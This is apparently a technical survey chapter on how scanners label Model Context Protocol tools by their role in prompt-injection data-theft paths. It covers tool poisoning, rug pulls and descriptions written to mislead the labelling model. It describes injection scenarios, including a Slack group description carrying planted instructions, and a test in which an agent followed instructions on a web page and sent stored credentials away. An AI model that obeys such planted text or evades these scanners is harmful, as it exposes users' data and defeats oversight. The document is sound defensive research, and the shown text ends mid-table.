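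Resisting three fixed styles of instruction is encouraging, but a real attacker could keep rewriting the text until it worked. Users can also stop an attack by refusing a call, if the client asks for approval. But the researchers cite Anthropic usage figures showing that about 20% of new users, and more than 40% of experienced users, let the agent act without any approval.

A tool's role label does not depend on which model the agent uses. `send_mail` can carry data to an attacker whether the agent runs on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, so a scanner that reads only tool metadata would give both agents the same warning.

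## How much metadata alone reveals: a test on 177 tools

The census reviewers could check GPT-4o's labels against little more than the tools' descriptions. Zhang and colleagues tested the labels from their system, MCPSEC (separate from the census's MCP-SEC), against stronger evidence, first the tools' source code and then the running tools. MCPSEC reads only each tool's name, description and input schema, and flags the tool if an attacker's text could plausibly reach the model through its output. It therefore labels untrusted-content tools, but not private-data tools or sinks.

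### What a description implies

The researchers call their approach *no-box analysis* because the analyst can neither inspect the software nor interact with it. The software's description still limits what it can be. Let M be a tool's metadata and I(M) the set of all programs that do what M describes. A weakness is *necessary* if every program in I(M) has it, and *plausible* if at least one does.

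Suppose M describes the first section's tool for listing issues, which might return their full text or only their numbers. Every program in I(M) has to read the issues, so strangers' text certainly reaches the tool, but it is only plausible that the text then reaches the model. MCPSEC flags plausible weaknesses as well as necessary ones because the researchers chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous tools.

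### How MCPSEC labels a tool

MCPSEC works in two stages. In the first (steps 1 to 4), the language model GPT-5.4 guesses what lies behind each tool, and fixed code checks whether the guesses are consistent with each other. In the second (step 5), the model rates the results.

1. The model reads the metadata of all the server's tools and lists the data stores and outside services that almost certainly lie behind them.
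2. For each tool, it adds less certain ones, such as a cache or a login component, and then merges duplicates.
3. For each tool, it describes which way data moves, whether the data is untrusted, and how the tool changes it.
4. The fixed code joins these guesses into paths and discards any path that does not run unbroken from a source an attacker controls to the tool's output.
5. The model rates each remaining path on four scales. If a path meets all four conditions for an attack, the model also writes a short attack scenario, and MCPSEC flags the tool.

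The code in step 4 stops a malformed path from reaching the final rating. It cannot verify that a path is real, so if the model invents a data store that is consistent with the rest, the path will pass.

| Rating | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload fidelity | The outside text arrives intact | – | Only a summary or metadata arrives |
| Attacker control | Anyone can write the text | Writing it takes an account or role on the platform | Writing it takes access to the user's own machine |
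| Semantic executability (how expressive the output is) | Ordinary language or code | – | Identifiers, fixed values or other structured data |
| Sanitization | No filtering | Length limits or truncation | Effective filtering, escaping or redaction |

"High" always means more dangerous, so a tool that filters nothing gets a high rating for sanitization.

### One tool, four ratings

The workplace chat service Slack lets companies define *user groups*, which are named lists of colleagues. One tool on a Slack server, `usergroups_update`, changes a group's name, handle, description or channels. It also returns the group's updated details, though it sounds like a tool that only writes. In a scenario produced by MCPSEC, an attacker first hides instructions in a group's description. When another user later asks an agent to rename the group, the tool's response includes that description.

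The four scales apply to this scenario as follows:

- **Attacker control** is medium, because the attacker needs a Slack account with permission to manage groups.
- **Semantic executability** is high, because a group description is free text.
- **Payload fidelity** is high if the reply repeats the description word for word.
- **Sanitization** is high if nothing filters the description on the way.

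A labeller can infer the first two ratings from what the tool does, but the last two depend on its code, which Glama has a copy of. After an update, the function copies the group's name, handle, description and several other fields from Slack's response into its reply without filtering them. The last two ratings are therefore high, and the scenario is sound.

The same file shows how little a tool's inputs can reveal about its output. Another function, which changes who belongs to a group, accepts only a group identifier and a list of user identifiers, yet its reply also includes the group's description. A third function returns the descriptions of the user's groups if the agent asks for a list, but not if the agent asks to join or leave a group, so no single rating for payload fidelity fits both uses.

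### The sample

Zhang and colleagues started with the 100 most-starred MCP servers on GitHub. After removing duplicates and unavailable projects, they drew 20 servers at random from the remaining 86. They took ten tools at random from each server, or all of them if it had fewer, which gave 177 of the servers' 612 tools. The sample includes web search services, browser controllers, collaboration services such as GitHub and Slack, and cloud platforms. All 20 servers had public source code, but the researchers withheld it from MCPSEC.

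Every server in the sample handles outside data, so untrusted-content tools are far more common in it than among MCP tools in general.

MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools. Members of the research team then independently rated the flagged tools on the same scales, first from metadata and then with the source code. The independent ratings should have reduced the anchoring that probably affected the census, but the raters were still judging their own team's system.

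### How the labels held up as evidence grew

| Evidence | Source of outside data | Ratings that matched people's | Tools that passed on usable outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Plausible for 96.5% | 83.6% (four ratings) | – |
| Metadata and source code | Correct for 93.7% | 66.4% (three ratings) | – |
| Running the tool | – | – | 72.7% |

Nearly all of MCPSEC's predictions about where a tool's data came from matched the source code, but its predictions about what the tool did with the data were much less accurate.

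The two averages in the table are not quite comparable. The evaluators did not rate attacker control again with the source code, because the code adds no evidence about who can write to a Slack group or a web page. An earlier version of the paper, in which the averages are 82.9% and 66.2%, gives the individual ratings:

| Rating | Agreement from metadata | Agreement with source code |
|---|---|---|
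| Payload fidelity | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Semantic executability | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| Sanitization | 79.0% | 71.3% |
| Attacker control | 84.6% | Not rated again |

Without attacker control, the average from metadata would have been 82.3%, so the missing rating explains almost none of the drop.

With metadata alone, MCPSEC agreed with human ratings 83.6% of the time. That is about as high as anyone could expect, since two evaluators who independently rated the same tools agreed with each other on about 80% of the ratings, counting those made with and without source code.

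MCPSEC's sanitization ratings were especially inaccurate. Judging by their source code, 132 of the 143 flagged tools (92.3%) did no filtering, so answering "none" every time would have been more accurate than MCPSEC, which was right for 71.3%. Working from metadata, MCPSEC often rated tools as partly protected when the evaluators saw no protection.

### What the tools return

The evaluators also read the source code to judge whether MCPSEC's attack scenarios could work. In the earlier version of the paper, they found 105 of the 143 plausible, three partly plausible and 35 implausible. They gave the following reasons for the 38 that failed at least in part, sometimes more than one for the same tool:

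- 24 tools reduced the outside text to things like identifiers, counts or status codes.
- 22 summarised or reformatted it in a way that spoiled the attacker's message.
- Nine got their data from a different source than MCPSEC had guessed.
- Six filtered it effectively.

Most of these tools were safe only because their developers had not needed to return the text. Later versions might return it.

Descriptions often omit what a tool returns because MCP does not require them to include it. Zhang and colleagues cite a tool described only as "mark a conversation as read", which might return the conversation or just a success message. By their count, the metadata of 66 of the 143 flagged tools gave some indication of the output. The evaluators found the attack scenario plausible for 86.4% of those 66 tools, compared with 62.3% of the others.

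Model Context Protocol (2025) makes the output schema optional, but it would help if it were required and accurate. For `usergroups_update`, the schema could show that the reply contains a text field called `description`. The labeller would still have to work out that someone other than the user may have written that text.

Filters are harder to detect from metadata. For example, GitHub's server by default removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text in code blocks from issues and pull requests before they reach the model. The description of `issue_read` doesn't mention this.

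Even with information about GitHub's filter, a labeller would have trouble rating it. The scale treats filtering as effective protection, but this filter removes only hidden material. Malicious instructions written in plain view, as in the Pacman issue, would get through. For a role label, ignoring such a filter would be safer than treating the tool's output as trusted.

The evaluators also ran the flagged tools with harmless inputs and compared the data each tool received with the data it returned. In the current version of the paper, 72.7% of the tools passed on outside text in a form that could carry an instruction. The figure was 76.2% in the earlier version, which counted 143 tools. Of those, 22 returned the text word for word, 87 returned it in another structure, and 18 returned only metadata. The other 16 returned nothing from outside, and were mostly tools such as Chrome DevTools'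 `click`, which presses a button on a web page and returns a confirmation.

### 94 of 95 confirmed tools

These checks covered only tools that MCPSEC had flagged, so they could not reveal vulnerable tools it had missed. To measure recall, the researchers returned to all 177 tools and tried to attack every one they could test safely. They counted a tool as vulnerable if an attacker could control its source, the tool retrieved that source, and the text reached the output in a form that could still carry instructions. The model did not have to follow the instructions, so the result, like a role label, did not depend on which model an agent used.

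For sources they controlled, the researchers planted a harmless code word in, for example, an issue, message or page title. They then called the tool and checked whether it returned the code word. Finally, they repeated the call and replaced the code word with a real malicious instruction inside their own copy of the server, so no live service ever held the instruction.

The researchers confirmed 95 vulnerable tools this way. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of them, a recall of 98.9%. They also tested a simpler baseline, in which a language model judged the tools directly and refined its answer over several turns. The baseline found 81 of the 95, a recall of 85.3%.

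Refining the answer seems to have made little difference. In the earlier version of the paper, a baseline that made a single call per tool found 80 of the 95.

This is better evidence than the census's similar recall for untrusted content, because the researchers established the roles of the 95 tools by testing them. However, one miss in 95 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The figure also covers only tools the researchers could test. They excluded, for instance, tools that needed a more expensive subscription or would have deleted something outside their control.

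### Labelling by field or by whole operation

The baseline's misses tended to come from classifying a whole operation as trusted without accounting for individual fields that an outsider could have written, such as a pull request's title. A tool that updates a pull request acts at the user's request and through the user's account, but it may return a title written by whoever opened the pull request.

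Collaboration services cause this problem more than web search does, because a Slack group or a GitLab project sits behind a login and looks internal, while a web page obviously comes from outside. Of the 15 confirmed tools that the single-call baseline missed, 11 belonged to collaboration services. MCPSEC did better because its first stage traces the data to its origin before the model rates the tool.

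A missed field matters most when the user has already removed the obvious untrusted sources. Suppose an agent has `read_file`, `send_mail` and Slack's `usergroups_update`, but no tool for browsing the web or reading messages. If the labeller marks the Slack tool as a trusted write operation, the scanner counts 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 paths. If it marks the tool as an untrusted source because the reply contains a description, the scanner counts 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If the agent had also kept the restricted `fetch_url`, the scanner would have reported at least one path either way.

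However, labelling by field can lead a labeller to suspect almost any tool, because most records in a collaboration service contain some text that another person wrote. From metadata alone, MCPSEC rated attacker control as medium for 11 tools where the evaluators saw no plausible attack. Most of these tools only write, and the evaluators found no way for them to return outside text, so the suspicion that was correct for `usergroups_update` was wrong here.

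### The price of high recall

MCPSEC flagged 81% of the sample, and the baseline flagged 55%.

| | MCPSEC | Self-refining baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tools flagged, out of 177 | 143 | 98 |
| Confirmed tools found, out of 95 | 94 | 81 |
| Recall on confirmed tools | 98.9% | 85.3% |
| Lowest possible precision | 65.7% | 82.7% |

The precision figures are minimums because the 82 unconfirmed tools are not all safe. Some return nothing from outside, but the researchers could not test others. For example, testing `usergroups_update` requires a paid Slack workspace and permission to manage groups. A correct label on an untested tool counts as a false positive.

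The other checks suggest a better estimate of MCPSEC's precision. The source code supported the attack scenario for 73.4% of the flagged tools, and 72.7% passed along usable text when run. At about 73% precision, roughly 104 flags would be correct and 39 would be false alarms.

High recall is less impressive when a labeller flags so many tools. Picking 143 of the 177 tools at random would find about 77 of the 95 confirmed ones, so MCPSEC found 17 more than chance. Picking 98 at random would find about 53, so the baseline found 28 more than chance. MCPSEC flagged 45 more tools than the baseline but found only 13 more confirmed ones. That may be worthwhile for a security team, which could read 45 more reports to find 13 dangerous tools, but an ordinary user might start to ignore the warnings.

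It is also unclear how much of MCPSEC's advantage comes from tracing the data and how much from flagging more readily. Changing the baseline's instructions until it also flagged 143 tools would help separate the two.

Precision would probably be lower on a more ordinary set of tools, for the same reason that CoDoC's fell when it moved from its training pool to the whole Android framework. If 104 of MCPSEC's flags were right and it missed only one tool, 105 of the 177 tools had the role and 72 did not. MCPSEC then wrongly flagged 39 of the 72, or 54%. In the census, only about one tool in five brought in untrusted content. With the same error rates, precision there would be

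0.2 × 0.99 / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.54) ≈ 0.31.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the harmless tools in the sample came from servers full of outside content. A tool like `get_time` should be much easier to recognize as harmless. Still, a user who installs mostly harmless tools should expect a larger share of alarms to be false than the 177-tool test suggests.

### From a label to a working attack

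The researchers carried out a complete data theft using one flagged tool, `evaluate_script`, from the Chrome DevTools server. The server lets an agent control a web browser, and the tool runs JavaScript in the current page and returns the result. The researchers stored test credentials in the browser, set up a web page containing planted instructions, and asked an agent to summarise the page. In two of three attempts, the agent followed the instructions, called `evaluate_script` with code that read the credentials, and sent them to a remote server. It refused in the third.

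In this attack, `evaluate_script` was an untrusted source, a private-data tool and a sink, because it could return text from a page, read the user's stored credentials and send data to any site. An agent with only this tool would therefore still have one path (1 source × 1 private-data tool × 1 sink). MCPSEC labels the tool only as an untrusted source, although its attack scenario for the tool also describes the theft.

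In the metadata, one of the two examples for the tool's `function` parameter fetches a page from `example.com`, which shows that the code can use the network. The other only reads the page's title. If the developer had included only the second example, the tool would have been just as dangerous but harder to recognise as a sink.

MCPSEC examines each tool separately, so it does not check for attacks that pass through several tools or servers. A scanner could use MCPSEC's labels for the set U in the flow condition, but it would need another labeller for P and S.

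### Cost and consistency

An analysis cost $1.65 per server on average, or roughly 19 cents per tool, since the sample had about nine tools per server. At that rate, labeling the 345 tools of the agent from the first section for this one role would cost about $64. A company could afford that, especially if many users share the results, but it is expensive for someone who wants to rescan a personal setup every day.

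Language models can give different answers to the same question, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MCPSEC's results can vary. The fixed code limits this variation but does not remove it. The researchers did not report how often a tool's label changed between runs, so a user cannot tell how far to trust a single scan that clears a tool.

### Why the metadata has to be true

MCPSEC assumes that metadata truthfully, though perhaps incompletely, describes what a tool is meant to do. If the description of a Slack tool omits what the tool returns, for example, MCPSEC considers several possibilities.

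The method needs this assumption because it draws conclusions about I(M), the set of programs that fit the description. When the description is true, the real program is in that set and must have any weakness that every program in the set shares. The real program may lie outside the set if the description is false, so MCPSEC's conclusions may not apply to it. For example, if a tool described as returning the time also returned text from a stranger's web page, no program that fitted the description would contain that path, so even a labeller that flags tools as readily as MCPSEC would have no basis for flagging it.

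The assumption suits the attacks Zhang and colleagues looked for. In their threat model, the user and the server's developer are honest, and the attacker is a third party who can only write text that the tool later reads. The GitHub exploit of May 2025 worked this way and used an official server with accurate descriptions.

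## When a description misstates what the tool does

Some tool descriptions are wrong. A developer may leave something out by accident, hide a capability on purpose, or write text meant to influence the model that assigns the labels. These problems cause different labelling errors, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

### Three ways to get a wrong label

Suppose a tool called `find_recipe` has the description "Searches the user's saved recipes by ingredient". The recipes contain the user's private notes, so a labeller should mark the tool as a private-data tool and nothing else. The developer could make that label wrong in several ways:

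| Problem | What the developer does | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Adds results from a public website where anyone can post recipes, but forgets to update the description | The untrusted-content label is missing |
| Accident | Adds the website search to the description but never builds it | The untrusted-content label is false |
| Concealment | Makes the tool copy every recipe to the developer's own server and doesn't mention it | The sink label is missing |
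| Influence | Mentions the website search, but adds a passage meant to persuade the labeller that the tool is harmless | The untrusted-content label may be missing, although the evidence for it is in the text |

If the agent also has `send_mail` and the website search exists, there is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 path. A stranger posts a recipe containing instructions, and the agent mails the stranger the user's notes. Without the untrusted-content label, the scanner counts 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 paths. If the tool has the label but the developer never built the search, the scanner reports one path when there are none.

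Accidental errors in a description can add or remove labels, but a developer who hides what a tool does or writes text to persuade the classifier almost always wants fewer labels. Hiding a tool's behavior is easy because neither the application nor the model sees its code. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) adds that a malicious developer can hide one harmful tool among several useful ones. Persuasive text in one tool's description could also have influenced the labels of the server's other tools in the census, because GPT-4o read all of a server's tools together.

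### How often descriptions and code disagree

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurement, based on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Its program, DCIChecker, collects each tool's description and code, including up to three levels of helper functions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two match. DCIChecker found a mismatch in 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had both a usable description and usable code (11.2%), or 9.9% of all the tools. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one mismatched tool.

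The true mismatch rate may be somewhat higher. The researchers checked 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had cleared. Eight of the flagged tools were fine, and five of the cleared ones had a mismatch. These counts give the reported recall of 97%, but in the full set DCIChecker cleared about eight times as many tools as it flagged. If 2.5% of those 15,123 cleared tools had a mismatch, as in the sample, DCIChecker missed about 380. Adding these to the roughly 1,830 correct flags gives about 2,200 mismatched tools, or 13% of those compared, and a recall of about 83%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five missed tools.

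Many mismatches have no effect on a tool's role, as four of the researchers' cases show:

| Description | What the code does | Effect on the three roles |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a message | Also returns a secret key from the computer's settings | The private-data label is missing |
| Converts a local PDF file to text | Uploads the file to an outside service | The sink label is missing, under a broad definition |
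| Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates | Probably none, since both kinds of data come from outside |
| Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions | None |

The PDF tool is a borderline case. Like `web_search`, it counts as a sink only under Bernstein's broader definition.

The most common mismatch, at 35.4%, was a description of something the code didn't do. Such descriptions are more likely to lead to false labels than to missing ones. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, but these include heavy disk use and changed settings as well as leaks. Mismatches therefore probably cause wrong role labels for well below 13% of tools.

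183 servers, 8% of the total, also accounted for 60% of the mismatches. A user who installs one of these servers gets several misleading descriptions at once, while most users get none.

Another 2,170 tools (11.3%) had no description. Shi and colleagues suspect that some developers don't realise that the Python software for MCP can take the description from a comment in the code. If the developer writes no comment, the tool has no description, and a labeller must classify it from its name and parameters alone.

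An earlier study, *Don’t believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covered 10,240 servers in several programming languages. Its program, MCPDiFF, uses a language model to list the functions in a server's code and in its README and manifest files, then measures how many of the code's functions those documents mention. The match was below 80% for 1,393 servers (13.6%), and below 40% for 314 of these.

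The two rates are similar but measure different things. MCPDiFF doesn't count documented behavior that the code fails to implement, which was the most common mismatch in the other study. It also compares the code with files written for people, while a scanner reads each tool's metadata. For example, Li and colleagues found that the documentation for a stock-trading server omitted functions that place and cancel orders. If the server lists those functions as tools, a scanner would still detect them. Another server, documented as a read-only connection to GitHub, contained a function that changes user information.

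A server's popularity was a poor sign that its description was accurate. The match was below 80% for 13.6% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars and for 24% of those with 1,000 to 9,999, though the second group had only 86 servers. The worst mismatches were rarer among more popular servers, and none of the 19 most popular had one. The rate also differed by marketplace, at 11% on one and 22% on another.

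Neither study separates accidental misstatements from deliberate ones, but many descriptions simply lack detail. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found that 65% of the descriptions covered only the tool's basic function, and only 7% contained any security information.

### Can a description sway the labeller?

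The wording of a question can shift a model's judgement even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Shi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the same 400 tools in two ways. When they asked whether the description was consistent with the code, the model found only 47% of the mismatches. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them, but about one in five of the mismatches it reported was false. A labeller prompted with "Is this tool safe?" could well miss more than one prompted with "How could this tool leak data?"

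Labelling a tool is harder when its description was written to avoid detection. The best evidence comes from *SkillMutator* (2026), which tested scanners of agent skills on harmful skills that a language model had rewritten to be evasive. Small models were unreliable scanners when a stronger model had rewritten the skill, while scanners about as capable as the rewriting model did much better. If role labelling works the same way, a small model would be unreliable at labelling tools whose developers used the best models to write the descriptions.

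Even when the writer isn't trying to evade detection, the choice of language model affects how much a scanner detects. In *SkillSecurer* (2026), switching the scanners to a DeepSeek model lowered their detection rates by 7 to 20 percentage points. Removing the language model from one scanner reduced the share of planted instructions it found from about 94% to about 2% in one test set, and from about 79% to about 1% in another.

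Some scanners instruct their model to treat the text it examines as data and ignore any instructions in it. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a scanner that does this and also searches for known patterns of injected text. The paper states that neither measure shows that the scanner can withstand deliberate manipulation, and leaves that test to future work.

These studies measured whether scanners caught harmful skills or planted instructions, not how often a persuasive description removes a role label. Researchers could test this simply and directly by taking tools with known roles, having one model write persuasive but otherwise accurate descriptions, and counting how many labels change. Until someone does this, recall figures like the census's 98% apply only to tools whose developers aren't trying to fool the labeller.

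### A clean description can still give the wrong role

A malicious description can also target the agent itself. In *tool poisoning*, an attacker puts instructions in a tool's metadata, which the agent's model reads as soon as the application connects to the server. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,348 such attacks, built using 45 real servers and 353 of their tools. Each test added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine ones and gave the model an ordinary request. An attack counted as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the attacker's instructions.

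Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against o1-mini. Every model refused in under 3% of cases. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

A poisoned tool description can affect an agent that never runs the tool, so the tool's role is almost irrelevant. Suppose an attacker poisons the description of `get_time`, which still returns only the time. A role labeller would correctly give it no label, because its output contains nothing untrusted. If the agent also has `read_file` and `send_mail`, the scanner counts 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 paths, yet the poisoned description could lead the agent to read a file and mail it to the attacker. The flow condition works only if the metadata isn't poisoned, so a scanner needs to check for that separately.

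That check can be quite accurate, at least on familiar attacks. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 1,440 tool descriptions. The malicious ones all came from MCPTox, and the benign ones came from well-known servers, including some by Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian. Three classifiers correctly labelled all 142 descriptions held back for testing, 48 of which were malicious. A set of fixed rules from Cisco's MCP scanner found only ten of the 48 and raised six false alarms, for an F1 score of 31%. The classifiers were less accurate at identifying the type of attack, with a best F1 score of 91% across ten attack types and the benign class.

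The perfect scores probably overstate how well the classifiers would do elsewhere. A classifier that misses up to 6% of attacks could plausibly catch all 48 by chance. A bigger concern is that language models helped write the MCPTox attacks from a few templates, so the classifiers may have learned the style of one collection. One classifier relied heavily on words such as "must" and "should" to identify attacks, and associated words such as "get" and "details" with benign tools. A random sample of tools from real servers would be a better test, as with CoDoC's Android methods. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that an attack written very differently could get through.

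A classifier that recognises commands also has no reason to object to the tool that repeats a message and returns a secret key. Its description is short, ordinary and free of instructions. The classifier would be right to pass the text as clean, and a role labeller reading the same text would still miss that the tool exposes private data:

| Tool | Correct result from a poison detector | Label from the description | True role |
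|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned `get_time` | Malicious | None | None |
| Message repeater that returns a key | Clean | None | Private data |
| Honest `send_mail` | Clean | Sink | Sink |

Shi and colleagues ran Snyk's Agent Scan on their 197 confirmed mismatches. It raised an alert of at least medium severity for 50 of them, though some of those alerts may have had nothing to do with the mismatch. It also flagged five of 40 tools that the researchers had constructed to leak data without declaring it. Agent Scan was not built to compare descriptions with code, so these low rates are not really a failure of the scanner.

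### Tracing data through the code

A scanner can avoid relying on the description by following data through the server's code. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, developed MCP-BiFlow for this purpose. It works much like the Android taint analysis described earlier, but in two directions:

1. It finds the code that runs when an agent calls each tool. This is harder than it sounds, because developers connect tools to code in many different ways.
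2. It marks the call's arguments and any content from outside as sources.
3. It follows the arguments forward to see whether they reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file or making a web request.
4. It follows the tool's output backward to see whether it contains outside content.
5. It discards paths that an effective safeguard blocks, and asks a language model only about ambiguous cases.

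Each direction of data flow is evidence for a different role. In the researchers' main example, a web fetcher, the address in the call's arguments reaches a web request, so the tool may be a sink. The page's text reaches the output, so the tool also brings in untrusted content. Both conclusions would hold whatever the developer wrote in the description.

MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers, while the best of four other programs found 11. The researchers list the same web fetcher as one of the two misses. MCP-BiFlow failed to trace the fetcher's arguments because the code unpacked them in an unusual way.

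They then ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 repositories. It produced 549 groups of suspicious paths, and after manual review the researchers confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Of these, 111 let an attacker run code. One was in a text editor whose tool for viewing files passes the file's path to a system command without proper checks. An attacker who can influence the path can run any command, so the tool can fill all three roles, like `execute-command` in the census, but a labeller relying on the description would call it only a private-data tool. The developer presumably didn't know that the tool could run arbitrary commands.

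These results can't serve directly as role labels. MCP-BiFlow produced suspicious paths for only 424 servers, or 3% of the repositories, while about one tool in five in the census brought in untrusted content. The researchers reviewed the riskiest findings for vulnerabilities, and an ordinary web fetcher that works as intended isn't one, though it brings in untrusted content. To label roles, the program would have to keep the harmless-looking flows it now filters out, and someone would have to add a definition of private data.

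MCP-BiFlow is designed for servers with honest developers, so the researchers didn't test it on code written to hide a flow, and it doesn't look for poisoned descriptions. It can fail to trace tools whose code the server generates or selects while running. It covers only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which account for nearly 80% of the servers the researchers collected. False alarms remain its main practical problem. In 122 of the 216 groups that the reviewers rejected in the first round, the user's input didn't control where a request went.

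### Running the tool with marked data

The other approach is to run the tool and observe its behaviour. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, now named SandScope, that plants unique marker strings in a computer's settings, in files and in the arguments of each call. It then calls the tools and searches their output for the markers. It can recognise a marker after some simple changes, such as conversion to base64, a common text encoding. It also records signs that a tool has tried to contact the network.

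If a marker from a file or setting appears in a tool's output, that is direct evidence for the private-data role. If the message repeater's secret key were a marker, SandScope would find it in the first reply. Network contact is weaker evidence for the sink role, because it doesn't show what the tool sent or who could read it.

In a test on 30 purpose-built programs, SandScope correctly identified 16 of the 18 that had something to detect and raised no false alarms on the other 12. The two it missed imitated malware that contacts an attacker's server, so concealed sinks are a weak point, although two programs are too few to give a useful miss rate.

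Real servers were harder to test. Among 100 popular repositories, the researchers identified 91 that they could try to run, and 35 of those completed a basic scan. Most of the rest failed to build or start, as many servers had in the census's execution tests. In a deeper test, 33 of the 35 ran again, and markers appeared in the output of 12. Some markers came from the call's own arguments, for instance when a tool repeated a bad search term in an error message, so 12 is not a count of servers with private-data tools.

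The researchers also compared the network contact they observed with what the tools' metadata had led them to expect:

| | Network contact observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata suggests network use | 5 servers | 14 servers |
| Metadata doesn't suggest it | 4 servers | 10 servers |

A labeller might miss a sink in the four servers in the lower left. In one of them, a desktop configuration tool tried to connect to an outside host. Tan and colleagues caution that the metadata may have been incomplete or their own classifier may have misread it. The 14 servers in the upper right are not evidence of false descriptions, since a tool might use the network only when given the right account or arguments.

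SandScope can miss data that a tool encrypts, compresses or summarises. It also avoids tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they write, create, update or execute something, because calling them could do damage. This precaution excludes sinks such as `create_pull_request` and means that the metadata still influences which tools SandScope tests. A malicious developer could also write a tool that behaves well during a short test.

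Both approaches struggle with remote servers. MCP-BiFlow needs code to analyze, and Zhang and colleagues found that 16% of registry servers have no public package or source code. A tester can send marked arguments to a remote tool, but can't plant files or settings on someone else's machine or watch its network traffic. Zhang and colleagues also found that 1,210 servers (6.4%) require a password or key to set up the connection. Even when a remote server's source code is public, an outsider can't easily confirm that the server is running that code.

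### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to treat the description as data. The labeller's instructions can mark where the description begins and ends, and the program can accept only a fixed set of labels as an answer. This takes almost no work. The description can still make the labeller choose a wrong label, but can't make it do anything else.

DCIChecker prompts a model with two opposite questions, whether a tool's description and code are consistent and whether they are inconsistent, and makes a third call to settle any disagreement. In the sample of 400 tools, this gave 96% precision and 97% recall, better overall than either question alone. The answers disagreed for 38% of the tools, so the method needed about 2.4 calls per tool instead of one. Shi and colleagues designed the method to correct the model's own bias, and it may be less effective against a developer who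 knows about both questions.

For tools with little or no evidence, a labeller can assume the worst, as Bernstein does, but this causes false alarms. Suppose an agent has 50 tools, including one untrusted-content tool and one private-data tool but no sink. If about 11% lack a description, as in Shi and colleagues' sample, that is roughly six tools. Giving all six every label would raise the number of paths from 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 to 7 × 7 × 6 = 294, even if all six were harmless. A person would then have to examine those six tools, or the user would have to remove them.

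A milder version of this rule lets a description add labels but never remove them. A tool with a parameter that accepts any web address keeps the sink label whatever its description says. This protects against misleading reassurances, but it also burdens honest developers, because the restricted `fetch_url` would count as a sink until someone confirmed its list of sites from the code.

A labeller can also compare the description with the input schema. If `find_recipe` has a parameter for an upload address, its description is incomplete. This check is quick and works on remote servers. However, the same developer writes both the description and the schema, and many hidden capabilities need no parameter. The PDF converter, for example, takes only a file path, and the upload happens inside the code.

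Comparing the description with the code is much more reliable where the code is available, but it takes longer and requires support for each programming language. If a language model does the comparison, comments in the code could also be written to influence it. A program such as MCP-BiFlow, which follows mostly fixed rules, is harder to influence this way. A labeller that has the code could also determine the tool's role from it and use the description only as a hint.

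A final option is to enforce the label. Shi and colleagues recommend isolating tools with uncertain behaviour and restricting where they can send data. A user could run a local server without network access if the labeller finds that the server doesn't need it. The PDF converter would then fail when it tried to upload the file, and the user would learn of the attempt from an error message. Some tools with honest but incomplete descriptions would also stop working until their developers corrected the descriptions. This option doesn't help with a remote server, because the user doesn't control the machine it runs on.

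## Changed tools and keeping labels current

A scanner's label can become wrong when the developer updates the tool or the user gives it access to more data. A change that makes a tool harmful after someone has approved it is called a *rug pull*, but an ordinary update can also change a tool's role.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The metadata | `fetch_url` could open only approved news sites, and its new description offers any site | Comparing the old and new metadata |
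| The code, under the same metadata | An email tool starts copying every message to its developer | Comparing the old and new code, or sometimes the tool's responses |
| The data or permissions behind the tool | A user gives GitHub's server a token that opens private repositories as well as public ones | Checking the account's permissions, or reading labels that the server attaches to each result |
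| The labeller | A company switches to a new model or a narrower definition of a sink | Keeping a record of the model and definitions behind each label |

A new labeller can give unchanged tools different labels. For example, `web_search` would lose its sink label if a company replaced Bernstein's broad definition with the narrower one.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes several forms of rug pull. An attacker can replace a tool's description, add a backdoor to its code, redirect the server's address to another machine, or compromise a package that the server depends on. The attacker can also spread the change over many small updates, none of which looks alarming. All of these methods except replacing the description can leave the tool's metadata unchanged.

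### Hash pinning and W003

*Hash pinning* detects changes in metadata. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Suppose an agent has `read_file`, `get_time` and the restricted `fetch_url`, with the description "Reads pages from approved news sites". Using shortened, made-up hashes, pinning works as follows:

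1. The scanner puts the name, description and input schema of `fetch_url` into a standard format.
2. It computes the hash, `4b7e`, and saves it when the user approves the tool.
3. At the next scan, it retrieves the metadata and computes the hash again.
4. If the result is still `4b7e`, it keeps the old label. If not, it warns the user, and a labeller should look at the tool again.

Invariant Labs built pinning into the first version of mcp-scan. The resulting warning has the code W003, "Entity has changed", and Invariant Labs explains that the change could be a rug pull. W003 doesn't show whether the tool's role has changed, as three possible updates to `fetch_url` illustrate:

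| Update | New hash | Warning | Actual paths |
|---|---|---|---|
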